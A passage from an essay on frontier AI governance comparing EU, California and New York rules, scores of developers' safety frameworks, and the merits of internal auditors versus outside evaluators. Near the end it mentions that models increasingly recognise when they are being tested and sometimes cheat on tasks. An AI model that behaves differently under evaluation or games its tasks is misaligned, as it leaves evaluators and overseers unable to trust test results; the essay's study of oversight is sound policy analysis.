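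A company gets that presumption only if the executive in charge of support and monitoring isn't also responsible for research or product development. Jared Kaplan was Anthropic's chief science officer when he became its Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), so he would be a poor fit for the role, though Anthropic may have given it to somebody else. The rule addresses the same conflict of interest that the Columbia board found at NASA.

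A company that has signed the Code may go ahead with a model only if it determines that the model's risks are acceptable, and the Code gives no individual a veto over that determination. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can overrule a company's decision to go ahead by restricting the model's sale or ordering its withdrawal.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe how the company reviews its risk assessments when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively internally, how it uses outside assessors, and how its internal governance ensures that these processes are carried out. The law mostly lets the company decide what those processes are, which is why OpenAI could write that it "may" consult outsiders.

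SB 53 is stronger on protecting employees who report risks. A developer can't retaliate against employees responsible for managing critical safety risks if they report a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, or a breach of the law, to the authorities or their own superiors. Large developers must also have an anonymous reporting channel. A reviewer who tells the chief executive that a model could cause a catastrophe is therefore probably protected, but one who says only that the tests are too weak to show whether it could may not be, because they haven't identified a specific danger. Thiokol's engineers were in much the same position the night before Challenger's launch.

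New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and required developers to put senior staff in charge of compliance. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December on the understanding that amendments would bring it close to California's law, and those amendments removed the ban. The act now mainly requires developers to publish and follow a framework and to report serious incidents, with a new state office to oversee compliance.

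| | A named person who can stop a model | Protection for that person or other safety staff | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | No | Signatories are expected not to retaliate against staff who report risks to authorities | Independent evaluators must test the model, with exceptions |
| California's SB 53 | No | Yes, for reporting serious dangers or breaches | No compulsory audit |
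| New York's RAISE Act | No | None in the act, though general state labour law protects some whistleblowers | No compulsory audit |

The EU exceptions cover models similar to ones already shown to be safe, and cases where the developer has looked for a qualified evaluator but couldn't find one. A company that has signed the Code needs one of these exceptions to skip outside evaluation. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) says EU law recommends outside evaluation but doesn't require it, which is a fair description only for companies that haven't signed.

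NPR reports that no law anywhere requires outside evaluation, but Crowell & Moring list a safety audit requirement in Illinois. They may be referring to different things, since auditing a company's procedures isn't the same as testing its model. In October 2026, California added laws that create a process for validating AI auditors. Congress is considering the FRONTIER Act, which includes independent evaluation.

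### What the developers had written down

The American laws largely hold companies to their own documents, so the contents of those documents matter. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve developers' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The researchers scored each criterion from 0% (not mentioned) to 100%, weighted the scores by importance, and averaged them over four equal parts, one of which was governance. Two researchers did the initial scoring, and two others checked it for consistency.

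The median overall score was 18%. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%. The median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was 0%, and only Anthropic described a similar position. Seven of the twelve companies scored 0% on internal audit. Stelling and colleagues also found that most companies used phrases like "may consider" for important steps such as a pause, and that it wasn't clear who made the final decision or held a veto.

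The study included all six companies that later signed the accord. Their governance scores were 49% for Anthropic, 35% for OpenAI, 23% for Nvidia, 16% for xAI, 15% for Meta and 11% for Google DeepMind. An internal team, an outside auditor and a board committee would therefore improve considerably on what the last four had put in writing, even without the power to stop anything.

The scores measure written promises, so a company with careful reviewers scores badly if its document is vague, and a company that ignores a good document still scores well. Stelling and colleagues give the example of xAI, which released Grok 4 without the report on test results that its framework promised. The 100% standard is deliberately ambitious. A company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would reach only 51% overall, but 75% on governance, where the median is 20%. This gap is the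 largest among the four parts, perhaps because companies can borrow governance practices from older industries without waiting for new science.

The authors disclose that they work for SaferAI, a nonprofit that helped write the framework of G42, the Abu Dhabi company that came third. They scored Anthropic's May 2025 policy, not the versions that replaced it in 2026.

### The case for an internal auditor

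In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023), the AI governance researcher Jonas Schuett argues for filling one of these gaps. He thinks an audit department could find safety practices that don't work, give the board a more accurate picture than management does, and give whistleblowers someone to approach inside the company.

That more accurate picture could have helped OpenAI's directors in 2023. An auditor might also have shortened the eleven-month gap in Anthropic's bioweapon filters. If an auditor had checked every system once a quarter and spotted a missing filter 80% of the time, the gap would have lasted a little over two months on average. That estimate includes six weeks until the next check and about three more weeks for checks that missed the gap.

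Schuett concedes that internal audit slows a company down, that senior management can capture it, and that it is only as good as auditors' ability to recognise bad practices. The last point may be the most serious for AI. An auditor can easily confirm that a filter is on, but judging whether a test for dangerous abilities is sound takes the same rare skills as designing one. He also presents internal audit as a first step that might not be enough.

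An AI developer could build such a department mostly by copying existing internal audit practice. Under the Institute of Internal Auditors' standards, the board approves the department's mandate and budget and decides who runs it, the auditors can see any records they need, and an outsider assesses the department at least every five years. The developer would also have to add engineers who can inspect training systems, and decide whether the auditors examine a model before release or only the process afterwards.

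An internal auditor doesn't normally have the power to stop anything. The auditor reports to the board, which decides whether to act, so the arrangement achieves little unless the board is willing to overrule the chief executive. Auditors lack this power because an auditor who had approved a release would later have to judge that approval. The cooling-off period for second partners in an audit is meant to avoid the same problem.

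### Whether outsiders would do better

Internal auditors still depend on the company for their salary and often hold its shares. They may also share its blind spots, because they learned what to look for from the people they check. External reviewers can avoid both problems, and they bring specialised knowledge, for example in biology, that even a large developer may lack. But the terms they currently work under greatly reduce these benefits.

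SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models know about biology, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to evaluate Astra before its release but received four, NPR reports. It cut back its testing. According to AEF-1, a standard that several evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. An evaluation of that length would have taken up almost all the time between OpenAI's first warning about Astra and the model's release. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, another evaluator, said that outsiders often get only 10 to 14 days' notice.

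Companies have reason to limit outsiders' access, since a stolen model or leaked training method could cost them billions, and someone could learn from a leaked test result how to misuse a model. But secrecy also lets a company control what the public hears. None of the twelve frameworks that Stelling and colleagues scored included a commitment not to interfere with external evaluators' findings.

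Money may also affect evaluators' independence. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that evaluators from the consulting firm Accenture would work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. Accenture also has a business relationship with Anthropic to promote its AI tools to other companies, and neither firm addressed the potential conflict in its press release. METR takes no payment from AI companies, but it has acknowledged that free use of their models, including unreleased ones, gives it a reason to stay on good terms with them. Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power".

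The shortage of experts is harder to solve. Few people can test a frontier model well, and many of them know the people whose work they would be judging. Politics may narrow the choice further. Eastland reports that Trump officials had distrusted many of the best-qualified evaluators because of their ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement whose supporters generally favour slower AI development. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, has called outside assessments "pseudoscience". A company that wants to avoid trouble might hire a big consulting firm that knows more about audits than about AI.

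Sacks's remark is unfair to the evaluators, but they admit that their methods are limited. Test results often don't predict what a model will do elsewhere, and models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. Even an independent evaluator can be fooled in the same way as the staff if both run the same kind of test. Alex Mallen, a researcher at Redwood Research, still thinks the findings can be very meaningful. He told NPR there is fairly strong evidence that when current models cheat on a task, they aren't pursuing a long-term goal beyond it.

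Most of these objections concern the terms on which outsiders now work, which could change. A regulator could choose the evaluator and collect the fee from the developer, which would weaken the evaluator's incentive to please the developer. Secure rooms on the company's premises would reduce the risk of leaks. However, making external review compulsory for all developers at once would spread the few good evaluators more thinly, and some companies would get a poorly done review that looked official.

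A company could address the problem of speed more simply by promising not to release a model until its evaluators have had it for 20 business days. This would give the board's committee time to read their findings before the release, though it wouldn't give the evaluators a veto. The company could start the 20 days early by giving the evaluators access while it was still testing the model itself.
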